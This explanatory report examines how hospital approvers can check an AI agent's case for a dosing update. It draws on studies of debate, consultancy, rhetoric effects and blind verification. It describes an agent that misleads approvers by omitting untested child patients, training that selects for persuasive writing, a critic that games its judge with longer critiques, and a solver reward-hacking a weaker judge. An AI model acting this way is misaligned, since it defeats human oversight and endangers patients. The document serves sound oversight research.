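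A wrong rationale can do harm even when the recommendation is right. Spitzer and colleagues had 160 people classify buildings by architectural style with different kinds of AI support. Incorrect explanations for correct advice made people perform worse, both with the AI's help and later when they worked alone. An approver who accepts a wrong reason for a good update may apply that reason to the next update, and so may every colleague who read the same case.

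### Linking claims to passages

Links to the raw record make the AI's claims easier to check. An approver can quickly confirm a true claim, and the passage behind a false one may expose the error. Some evidence supports including links. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on general knowledge questions by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

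But looking things up can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each judged an AI's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. The AI was right 75% of the time. After their research, participants were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who found support for any one claim became more confident in the whole conclusion.

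Half of the participants also received the AI's list of points to check, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. Ten people who did the same research without AI help also scored 73%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested checks likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In the original dosing case, the sentence "All dosing tests passed" is true, and a link to the results would confirm it. An approver who clicked the link would become more confident in an update that harms small children. Links help approvers catch false statements, but a case can also mislead by omission, and an omitted fact has no sentence to attach a link to.

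The hospital can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which questions every case must answer, including what the tests did not cover. The agent must then either disclose the gap, leave a visible blank or make a false statement that someone can check. The case should link to complete results, because an agent that selects excerpts can leave out the same facts it omitted from the case.

The most useful facts may be those that an approver can combine with their own knowledge. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which people undervalued explanations that complemented their private information, even though such explanations improved their decisions. The clinical safety lead already knows that children need separate tests, so the ages of the test patients are more useful to the lead than another paragraph about why the update is safe. Because approvers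 may also undervalue such facts, the ages belong in the case itself and not only behind a link.

### Two versions of the dosing case

The following version asks approvers to trust the agent:

> This update improves dose calculation. It passed comprehensive testing, including all 412 dosing tests, with no safety concerns. The change is small, low-risk and consistent with established practice. I recommend approving it.

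This version allows them to check:

> The change is a new rounding rule for doses below 5 mg (link: old and new code). All 412 dosing tests passed (link: full results). The test patients were aged 18 to 91 (link: patient list), but the software also calculates doses for patients under 18 (link: dosing tables), which were not tested. The change is unsafe if the new rule gives a small child a different dose from the one in the dosing tables. One suggested check is to calculate the dose for a child who weighs 8 kg and compare it with the table.

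Both versions state that 412 tests passed. The first describes the testing as "comprehensive" but gives approvers no way to check that. The second gives the patients' ages, so the clinical safety lead can see that the tests left out children, even without thinking to ask about age.

The hospital requires the line on what the agent did not test. If the agent wrote "Not tested: nothing", the patient list would contradict it. In the first version, which lacks this line, the agent can leave out children without writing anything false.

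A description of what changed also replaces "Improves dose calculation". The engineer can compare the old and new code, and the clinical safety lead can see that the change affects small doses, which small children often receive.

The first version describes the change as "low-risk", while the second states what would make it unsafe. The approvers should decide how much risk to accept, but the analysts who worked with Claude Code usually adopted the agent's preference on such judgements. If the case states a condition for refusal, the approvers know what to check and can still make that judgement themselves.

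The suggested check could reveal a reason not to release the update. If the calculator and the table disagree, the clinical safety lead has found the error without having to argue with the agent. But the agent could suggest a check that it knows the update will pass, so the lead should feel free to choose a different weight or drug.

Finally, the second version makes no recommendation. The approvers will guess that the agent favours release, but the text does not give them a conclusion to defend. This version takes longer to use, especially if they open the links, and it would lose much of its value if they only skimmed it. If the hospital wants an approver to form a first impression without the agent's influence, it also has to consider when that person reads the case.

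All three approvers still rely on the same case, however well the hospital designs it. If the agent misreads the patient list and reports that the tests included children, all three may believe it. In the earlier example, 15% of bad updates came with a highly misleading case, and three readers jointly missed 11.0% of all bad updates. Suppose a better format cuts that 15% to 5% and the approvers' miss rates for each kind of case stay the same. The joint miss rate falls to 3.7%, a large improvement. But each approver now misses 11.8% of bad updates, and three independent approvers with that miss rate would jointly miss only 0.16%. The effective number of approvers has risen from 1.4 to just 1.5.

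## Having a second AI argue against approval

An agent that proposes an update is a poor choice to write a strong case against it. The hospital could give that job to a second AI, so that approvers read arguments for and against release before they decide. Researchers call this debate, and have mostly studied it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. An approver who can't check every line of a proposal is in a similar position.

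### How consultancy and debate work

In consultancy, one AI argues to a judge for one answer. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, one of which is right.
2. The researchers assign the AI one of the answers, which may be the wrong one.
3. The AI argues for that answer over several rounds, and the judge can ask it questions.
4. The judge chooses an answer.

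Debate adds a second AI that argues for the other answer. Each AI can read what its opponent wrote in earlier rounds and attack it. The judge reads the whole exchange and then chooses an answer.

An ordinary AI-written case resembles consultancy in that the agent argues for release whether or not the update is safe, the approvers can question it, and nobody argues the other side. But an agent usually recommends the option it has assessed as best, while a consultant in an experiment may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that having to defend such answers can make consultancy look weaker than it is.

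Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent with all the evidence and an opponent needs to find only one contradiction. In the dosing example, the agent can write two persuasive pages in favour of release, but the sentence "No test patient was under 18" is enough to undermine them. This fails if the opponent doesn't find the contradiction, or if the judge doesn't see why it matters.

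Experiments on AI debate between 2022 and 2024 gave mixed results. In the earliest, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Debate did better when the debaters could read a source text that the judge could not see, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used science-fiction stories. Debaters could quote the decisive passage, so some of the benefit came from giving judges missing evidence rather than helping them weigh arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They compared debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer, and with judges answering directly, without AI help. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not consistently beat direct answers. An approver who never opens the raw record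 is like a judge who can't see the story, and may gain more from a debate than a colleague who has read everything.

### A debate experiment with 507 people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both arrangements on people. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

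Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for the two statements in three rounds of up to 100 words each. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions. The 507 participants across five experiments were not experts and were told not to look anything up. Roughly half started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

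The table shows the results for people who judged alone. The numbers who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 16 | 19 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 18 | 4 |
| Average confidence before (0–100) | 57 | 58 |
| Average confidence after | 73 | 68 |

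Many people changed their minds after consultancy, but about as often for the worse as for the better, as we would expect if they moved towards whichever answer the consultant defended. They also became much more confident, so an organisation that asked them how sure they were would have thought the consultation had helped.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Its final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. Only 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy, which is stronger evidence.

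Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. The benefit may carry over to related questions, but again the difference could be due to chance.

These debates may have been easier to judge than a debate about a real proposal. The researchers required the false side to argue consistently from the false general belief, so in the supersonic debate it had to maintain that commercial supersonic flight did not work, while its opponent could point to Concorde. A misleading case for the dosing update might contain no false claim to attack, so the opponent would have to notice that it left something out.

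### Voting and discussion after a debate

Carro and colleagues also studied whether groups judged debates better than individuals. They sorted people from three of their experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. Rather than convene the groups to vote, they counted the answers each person had given before any discussion. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups, up from 43.1% before the debate. When they gave more weight to confident people's answers, the figure was 65.3%, up from 45.8%.

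Most of the improvement came from the debate rather than from voting. Across the three experiments, individuals were right about 59% of the time after reading the debate, so taking a majority added only about four points. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of groups with the right answer from 45 to 47.

In one of these experiments, 127 people then discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. Seven people switched from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AIs that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

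This is weak evidence that voting works better than discussion. The 62.5% is for groups and the 62.2% is for individuals, and the two are almost the same anyway. The results do show that discussion made people surer of their answers without making them more accurate.

A separate experiment with AI judges gives more reason for caution. Researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false belief about a topic, then formed panels of three in which two judges shared a belief. The judges read a debate, gave an answer and discussed it. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. Being right gave the minority no clear advantage, as its judges abandoned correct answers 25.8% of the time and corrected wrong ones 17.7% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced its accuracy from 49.0%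 to 44.0%.

People may not behave like copies of one model that have been told what to believe, and the human groups showed no such decline. But when any approver can veto a proposal, the panel often depends on one person who has noticed a problem. If that person gives in to the majority during discussion, the panel loses the veto that would have stopped a bad update.

### When rhetoric moves the judge

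Debate helps only if judges respond to evidence more than to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people, each of whom read one debate about a detective story. One AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each AI described the facts, made its argument and then rebutted its opponent.

In 64 of the 68 debates, the researchers altered one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways. The altered side kept returning to an early fact, used faulty logic, used legal or technical jargon, or wrote more. The researchers altered the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect.

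People chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the researchers had altered the first speaker's text, and 49.7% when they had altered the second speaker's. Half of this gap, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The shift occurred whether or not the altered side was right. The estimates for the four alterations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

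The effect may depend on which speaker's text was altered, which the average would not show. In the four unaltered debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker's suspect. Altering the first speaker's text did not increase that share, while altering the second speaker's text reduced it by 21 percentage points. Only 72 people read an unaltered debate, so this pattern is uncertain.

The researchers also selected the altered texts in advance. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers regenerated any text unless the alteration moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it. The 8.6-point shift therefore comes from texts chosen for their persuasiveness, and unselected texts with the same kind of rhetoric would probably move people less. The estimate is probably too high for an agent that writes plainly and has no incentive to win approvals. But training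 an agent on past approvals would also select for persuasive writing, over many more attempts and with people as the judges, so the shift could be larger for such an agent.

The judges may also have been partly justified in finding the longer texts more convincing, because those texts contained an additional reason and supporting facts.

The 30% of people who recognised the rhetoric and correctly identified the altered side were no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%), though they chose that side less often (48% against 63%). This makes sense, because the altered side was right about half the time. An approver who distrusted polished writing would refuse well-argued good updates as well as bad ones.

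People who explained their choice by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other reasons. In a story about a stolen necklace, where the decisive clue was the marks a guest's heels had left in the carpet, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. But people chose what to rely on, and most of those who cited physical evidence had read one of the two easier stories. Pointing approvers to such evidence might therefore help less than these figures suggest.

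Liu and colleagues did not compare debate with consultancy, so their results don't show that approvers would do better with a one-sided case. The same rhetoric might be even more persuasive if nobody replied to it. Their participants also could not check what either side wrote against the original story. The two experiments are compatible, because an opponent can correct some mistakes even if style still influences the verdict.

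The results on confidence differ, however. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. In the detective experiment, people who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. An organisation should therefore not give more weight to confident approvers unless it has found that they are more accurate on its own proposals.

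### Diverse juries

A debater might win by exploiting a weakness in one judge. As Carro and colleagues report, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that a jury whose members have different weaknesses could reduce this risk. They also predict that adding jurors will not help if all of them share the same bias.

Carro and colleagues tested the proposal only on AI judges. Their diverse panels mixed five models with different demographic personas. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. Uniform panels of the same size went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the diverse panels, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer only 11.1% of the time, and those who were wrong corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. Panels of three showed a similar but weaker pattern, which could be due to chance. Uniform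 panels were not significantly more accurate with seven judges than with three.

The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so we can't tell which helped. They did not test voting in diverse panels or compare diverse and uniform groups of people. Voudouris and colleagues worry most about a debater that searches for whatever claim would best fool a particular jury, but the debaters in this study argued for assigned statements.

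The proposal is plausible but untested for human panels. The hospital's three approvers have different training, but this would offer little protection against a false statement about the test results, because none of them can recognise it as false from their training alone.

### Who should write the opposing case

The AI that writes the opposing case has to be good at finding faults, and the approvers have to check what it finds. Elasky and colleagues observed both conditions in an experiment in which one AI answered programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mostly by helping the judge recognise wrong answers.

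In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. For one judge, the share of correct verdicts that showed signs of checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Human approvers might also assume the second AI has done the checking. To guard against this, the hospital could ask each approver to record what they opened to test the main objection.

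A long exchange may be unnecessary. In the same experiment, the critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not produce the same benefit as a critic. For the hospital, one short objection is probably more useful than another AI-written summary of why the update is safe.

The hospital also has to decide whether the second AI must always oppose release. If 950 of 1,000 updates are good, an AI that must always argue for refusal will argue for the wrong decision 95% of the time, and approvers may learn to ignore it. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the answer, but it then mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, which could reassure an approver who should refuse. A reasonable compromise is to have the second AI state the strongest reason for refusal and how to check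 it, without having to recommend refusal.

### Access to the raw record

A second AI that reads only the agent's two pages can criticise the reasoning, but it can't know which patients the tests left out. With direct access to the raw record, it could write:

> All 412 dosing tests used patients aged 18 or over (link: patient list). The update changes doses below 5 mg, which small children often receive (link: dosing tables). The strongest reason to refuse is that nobody has tested these doses for children. A reviewer can check this by looking for any patient under 18 in the full test results.

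The clinical safety lead can confirm this objection in a minute, and a well-written reply from the agent would not change the patient list. The hospital should not let the agent choose which files the second AI sees.

### Using one model for both sides

Debate can be useful even when the same model argues both sides. Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its solutions. A weaker AI judged each solution, and training rewarded the solver when the judge accepted it and the critic when the judge rejected it. Without a critic, the solver learned to get wrong answers accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%.

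In early versions of the experiment, however, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, although this left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. An organisation that rewarded its second AI for every refusal could create the same problem and reject many good updates. It would be safer to limit the length of both cases and reward the second AI only for objections that turn out to be correct.

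Two copies of one model may also misread the same file in the same way, and then neither will raise the problem. Using a model from another developer should reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because strong models often share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) found this in panels of AI judges.

The order of the two cases may matter too. In the detective experiment, people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story always used the same order, and there were only four stories, so some of this difference may reflect how hard each story was. As a simple precaution, the hospital can still show some approvers the case for release first and others the case for refusal first.

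### Recording votes before discussion

Each approver should record a decision and the main reason for it before hearing the others' views. This preserves a lone objection that the approver might drop during discussion, and it lets an auditor see later whether the approvers independently made the same mistakes.

The approvers can then talk, which is still useful for sharing facts, such as who has opened the test results. But a recorded refusal should stand until someone resolves the objection with evidence from the raw record. Disagreement from two colleagues is not enough reason to withdraw it.

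### One debate read by three approvers

If all three approvers read the same debate, the debate is a shared source. It can mislead all of them if the second AI misses the fault, wrongly concedes that the tests were complete, or raises a valid objection that the agent answers with a persuasive falsehood.

In the hospital's original example, 15% of bad updates came with a highly misleading case, and three readers jointly missed 11.0% of all bad updates. Suppose the second AI exposes the problem in half of those misleading cases, and approvers then miss these updates no more often than other bad ones. The joint miss rate falls to 5.5%, which may well justify the cost of the second AI. But as with a better format for the case, the effective number of approvers rises only from 1.4 to about 1.5.

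The debate could also make the remaining misleading cases more dangerous. If the second AI raises only weak objections to them, approvers may conclude that there is nothing serious to find. If each approver then misses 97% of these updates instead of 90%, the joint miss rate rises from 5.5% to 6.9%.

Even a modest influence from style can let many more bad updates through when it affects every approver. Suppose three otherwise independent approvers each miss 20% of bad updates, and the agent's rhetoric raises this by 8.6 percentage points, the shift in the detective experiment. Each approver's miss rate rises by less than half, to 28.6%, but the share of bad updates that all three miss almost triples, from 0.8% to 2.3%.

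## Having approvers judge before they read the AI's case

Even with better formats and opposing AIs, all three approvers still start from the same text. The hospital can also have them read it later, after each has examined the raw record and reached a verdict on the update. The agent's wording then doesn't influence that first verdict, and the approvers can still use anything helpful in its case afterwards.

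### How the procedure works

For each type of proposal, the hospital decides in advance, without the agent, which parts of the raw record each approver will examine. The approver then takes five steps:

1. Read a list of what changed. The software that stores the code can produce this without the agent.
2. Examine the chosen parts of the raw record.
3. Record a verdict (approve, refuse or undecided), the reasons for it and a confidence rating from 0 to 100.
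4. Open the AI-written case. The approval software keeps it locked until the approver has entered a first verdict, which nobody can edit afterwards.
5. Record a final verdict. If it differs from the first, name the fact that caused the change and where the raw record shows it.

Approvers sometimes overlook or misread a fact, and may notice the mistake when they read the AI's case. They can then name the fact they missed. An approver who can write only that the case was convincing has no good reason to change their verdict. A second confidence rating can show that the case influenced an approver whose verdict stayed the same, for example if their confidence in a refusal falls from 85 to 55.

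Here is how the clinical safety lead might handle the dosing update, with illustrative times:

| Step | What the clinical safety lead does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of changes | Sees a new rounding rule for doses below 5 mg | 1 |
| Raw record | Opens the dosing tables, which include children, and the list of test patients, the youngest of whom is 18 | 10 |
| First verdict | Writes "Refuse. Nobody tested doses for children. Confidence 85." | 3 |
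| AI-written case | Reads two pages that report passed tests and recommend release | 4 |
| Final verdict | Writes "Refuse. The case does not mention children. Confidence 85." | 2 |

This takes 20 minutes, compared with perhaps five to read the case and sign. The lead already knows who the tests covered before reading that they passed.

The lead might instead learn from the AI's case about a separate set of tests on 60 children, in a folder the lead had not opened. The lead could then check those results, change the verdict to "approve" and link to the results in the log.

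### The fingerprint that four examiners got wrong

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and an FBI computer search produced 20 possible matches. An FBI examiner concluded that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed, but both already knew the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and a court-appointed expert also agreed with the match. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified an Algerian man as the source of the print.

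The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) contains some support for keeping the first conclusion from later examiners. The unit chief admitted that knowing his colleagues' conclusions had biased his review, because he thought highly of their skills. Since taking the post in 2001, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had completed thousands of identifications.

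However, the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that the verification procedure caused the error. The second examiner had left no notes and declined an interview, and colleagues said he would not let another examiner's opinion sway him. The two men's prints were also unusually similar, with as many as ten features in matching positions, so examiners working separately might have made the same error. The court's expert made it too, although he had no FBI colleagues to please. His agreement is better evidence against pressure from colleagues than against the influence of knowing their answer, because the court had asked him to review the FBI's identification, so he presumably knew what the FBI had concluded.

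The evidence about how the first examiner went wrong is stronger. After he found the ten similar features, he began to see others in the blurred print from Madrid that were not there, because Mayfield's clear print had suggested them. The Inspector General concluded that the examiner would probably have avoided this mistake if he had documented the features of the Madrid print before comparing it with Mayfield's. An approver who opens the test results after reading about "comprehensive testing" could similarly find what the AI's case led them to expect.

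The Inspector General recommended that examiners record what they see before making a comparison, and that the FBI adopt procedures for blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion.

### Sequential unmasking

In forensic science, sequential unmasking means giving an examiner information in stages. The examiner first analyses the trace from the crime scene and records its features, then sees the suspect's sample and compares the two. Other information that might bias the comparison, such as a confession or a colleague's opinion, comes later or not at all. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but the original stays on file so that others can see what changed and when.

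The hospital could follow a similar order, showing its approvers the raw record first, then the AI-written case, then any objection from a second AI, and finally the other approvers' verdicts. If approvers update their verdict at each stage, an auditor can see which source changed their minds.

An approver can sometimes decide from the raw record alone, unlike a fingerprint examiner, who has to see the suspect's print before declaring a match. If the clinical safety lead finds that nobody tested the new rule on children, the hospital can refuse the update before anyone reads the agent's two-page justification.

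### Pathologists who saw an earlier diagnosis

A randomised trial measured the influence of a colleague's conclusion more directly. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022), 149 pathologists each diagnosed 18 skin biopsies, ranging from harmless to invasive cancer, then diagnosed the same biopsies again at least a year later. Nobody told them that they had seen these biopsies before, according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*. The second time, for a random subset of the biopsies, they also saw another pathologist's diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than their own first diagnosis.

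Pathologists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 52% more likely to raise their own than those who saw none (95% confidence interval 34% to 73%). If 20 in 100 would have raised theirs anyway, about 30 would after seeing the more severe diagnosis. Those who saw a less severe diagnosis were 38% more likely to lower theirs (19% to 59%).

The Hospitalist (2022) reports that even pathologists who had been right the first time were almost twice as likely to change to a more severe diagnosis if they saw one. About a third of participants had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them. A more severe diagnosis seemed to sway these participants somewhat less than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. A less severe one swayed both groups about equally.

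The trial shows that seeing an earlier opinion makes a second opinion less independent, but it does not establish that blind second opinions are more accurate overall. The diagnosis shown to pathologists always differed from their own, so it could mislead those who had been right and help those who had been wrong. In ordinary practice, the first diagnosis often agrees with the second, and when they differ, the first may be better. A pathologist at the Mayo Clinic told The Hospitalist that the first report sometimes contains critical information. Elmore suggested examining the biopsy "at least initially" without the report, which would still allow the pathologist to read it later, as approvers do with the AI-written case.

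### Nurses who were supposed to check separately

Hospitals have required separate checks of medicines for decades, but there is little evidence about whether the separation helps, partly because nurses rarely keep their checks separate. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required two nurses to check 3,563 of those doses independently and explained in detail how to do so.

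| What happened | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed check, in which one nurse told the other what to expect | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Since almost all of the double checks were primed, this is evidence that a primed check adds little. Thirty-six doses are far too few to find out whether independent checks work better.

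When the policy let nurses choose whether to double-check a dose, the doses they double-checked had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37). Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have a reason to, but they may also have chosen doses that differed in other ways.

In a more recent simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in scenarios with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second nurse who was required to check separately. Pairs caught 78% of the errors and single nurses 66%. If the nurses in each pair had performed as well as they did alone and made unrelated mistakes, they would have caught about 89%. By that comparison, two nurses caught only as many errors as 1.4 independent nurses would have, even though they checked separately.

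The benefit depended on the nurses' experience. Among nurses with at least five years of clinical work, independent double checks caught 83% of errors and single checks 63%. Among less experienced nurses, the figures were 67% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. These nurses also caught fewer errors as the first of two checkers than alone, which suggests they relied on the second check. In Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, the researchers use these results to argue against mandatory double checks.

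The simulation compared two separate checkers with one, not with two who conferred, so even this experiment can't isolate the value of independence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only three studies that reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. It concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors or harm. The hospital therefore can't cite proven success with medicines to justify asking approvers for a verdict before they read the AI's case. The reasons to try it are that an earlier opinion has been shown to sway experts, and that policies requiring independence often fail if people can easily ignore them. Locking the case until approvers have given their first verdict makes it harder for them to slip back into primed checks.

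### Reading the AI's advice second

For several years, researchers have studied ways to make people think before they accept AI advice. They call this cognitive forcing, and one method is to ask for a decision before revealing the advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

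*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much reading order matters. The researchers asked 278 people to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in random order, and rated the product again after each. To study what happened when the summary and the reviews conflicted, the researchers reversed claims in some summaries, for example by turning praise for a camera's battery life into complaints.

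The AI summaries had more influence on participants who read them before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and only the reviews could displace an impression that participants had already formed. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

If approvers respond in the same way, reading the raw record first would reduce the influence of the AI's case but not the influence of the record. An approver who had already read the case could still benefit from opening the record. But opinions about garbage bags have no right answer, and a few reviews are much easier to read than test results. The experiment supports putting the record before the case, but it doesn't show how many more bad proposals approvers would catch.

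### Abandoning the first verdict

An approver's first judgment offers no protection if they drop it as soon as the AI disagrees. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, only 21% of people who were right at first on the income task kept their answer when all three AIs disagreed with them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that professionals also shift their judgments toward an AI's. Pathologists made an estimate before and after seeing the AI's, and on average they moved about halfway toward it (a weight of 0.51, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely). The shift appeared to be larger under time pressure. Moving halfway may be sensible for a number, since the average of two estimates is often better than either. But an approver has to sign or refuse, so a similar shift could reverse the decision.

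In the earlier example, three readers of the same case jointly missed 11.0% of bad updates, and giving one of them independent evidence cut this to 2.5%. Suppose that approver is the clinical safety lead, who judges from the raw record first but then drops half of the correct refusals whenever the case is highly misleading. The joint miss rate rises to 7.4%, losing more than half of the gain. Under the procedure, approvers must therefore give a fact from the raw record before changing a verdict.

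The log can show how often approvers give way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a way to classify decisions after AI advice, which is simple to apply here because the agent's case always favours approval. When an approver refused at first, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Kept the refusal | Changed to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposal | Correctly relied on their own judgement | Over-reliance |
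| Good proposal | Wrongly relied on their own judgement | Correctly relied on the AI |

If an approver's first verdict was to approve, the log can't show whether they relied on the AI's case, because the case supported the same decision.

An auditor has to look at bad and good proposals separately. Suppose the clinical safety lead initially refuses 40 of the 50 bad updates and 95 of the 950 good ones, then reverses 60% of the refusals in each group, the rate at which analysts in the coin-flip experiment switched when the agent disagreed. The lead has now approved another 57 good updates and 24 bad ones. A manager who reviewed all 81 reversals would find that 70% of them were right, but the lead now misses 34 of the 50 bad updates instead of 10.

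### Sticking to a wrong verdict

Recording a verdict may also make people too reluctant to change it. Cohen and colleagues examined 206 cases in which a student's first answer to a visual puzzle differed from the AI's. More confident students were less likely to adopt the AI's answer (the odds ratio was 0.58, where 1 would mean no association). The analysis controlled for whether the student and the AI were right, so this was not simply because confident students had better answers. The study does not show that writing down a first answer caused the resistance, since every student wrote one down.

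The FBI's response in the Mayfield case is a more serious example. In April 2004, Spanish police reported that Mayfield's prints did not match. Two days later, before finding out why, FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident" in the match. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should first have learned why the Spanish police disagreed, then asked an examiner who had not already committed to a conclusion to review the match.

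The hospital can use the same remedy when the lead refuses an update and remains unconvinced by facts in the agent's case that seem to answer the objection. A fresh approver can check those facts in the raw record without knowing who took which side. Allowing "undecided" as a first verdict should also help, because an approver who hasn't found enough evidence then has no position to defend.

### Time and careless first verdicts

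If the lead spent 15 extra minutes on each update, 1,000 updates would take about 250 more hours. In the earlier example, giving one of three approvers independent evidence stopped about four more bad updates per 1,000. If judging from the record first worked as well, the lead would spend around 60 hours for each additional bad update stopped. That is little time to prevent an update that could harm children, but a lot to prevent a bad change to a menu's colour.

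Approvers under time pressure may enter "Looks fine, confidence 90" just to unlock the case. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks or do them badly. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, having no second nurse available and a belief that the risk was low. Training and reminders improved adherence in some studies, but the evidence was limited. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and giving staff the time and tools to do them.

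The English health service may go further and have one nurse check medicines instead of two. NIHR (2025), its research funder, describes a five-year programme in which researchers are developing a safe way to do this and will study whether it saves money without increasing harm to patients.

The hospital could similarly require first verdicts only for updates that affect doses, and only from the approver who knows most about dosing. It can discourage careless entries by asking a question that the approver can answer only from the raw record, such as the age of the youngest test patient. A correct answer would not prove that the lead thought carefully about children, but finding it would require them to look at the decisive fact. Having all three approvers examine the same files first would take three times as much work, and an error in those files could still mislead them all. That is a reason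 to divide the raw record among them.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Separate judgements can also save time by reducing how often a second person is needed. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person decides.

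The result is correct if both are right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is right too. With h as the chance that a person is right and m as the chance that the AI is right, and assuming independence:

chance of a correct result = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

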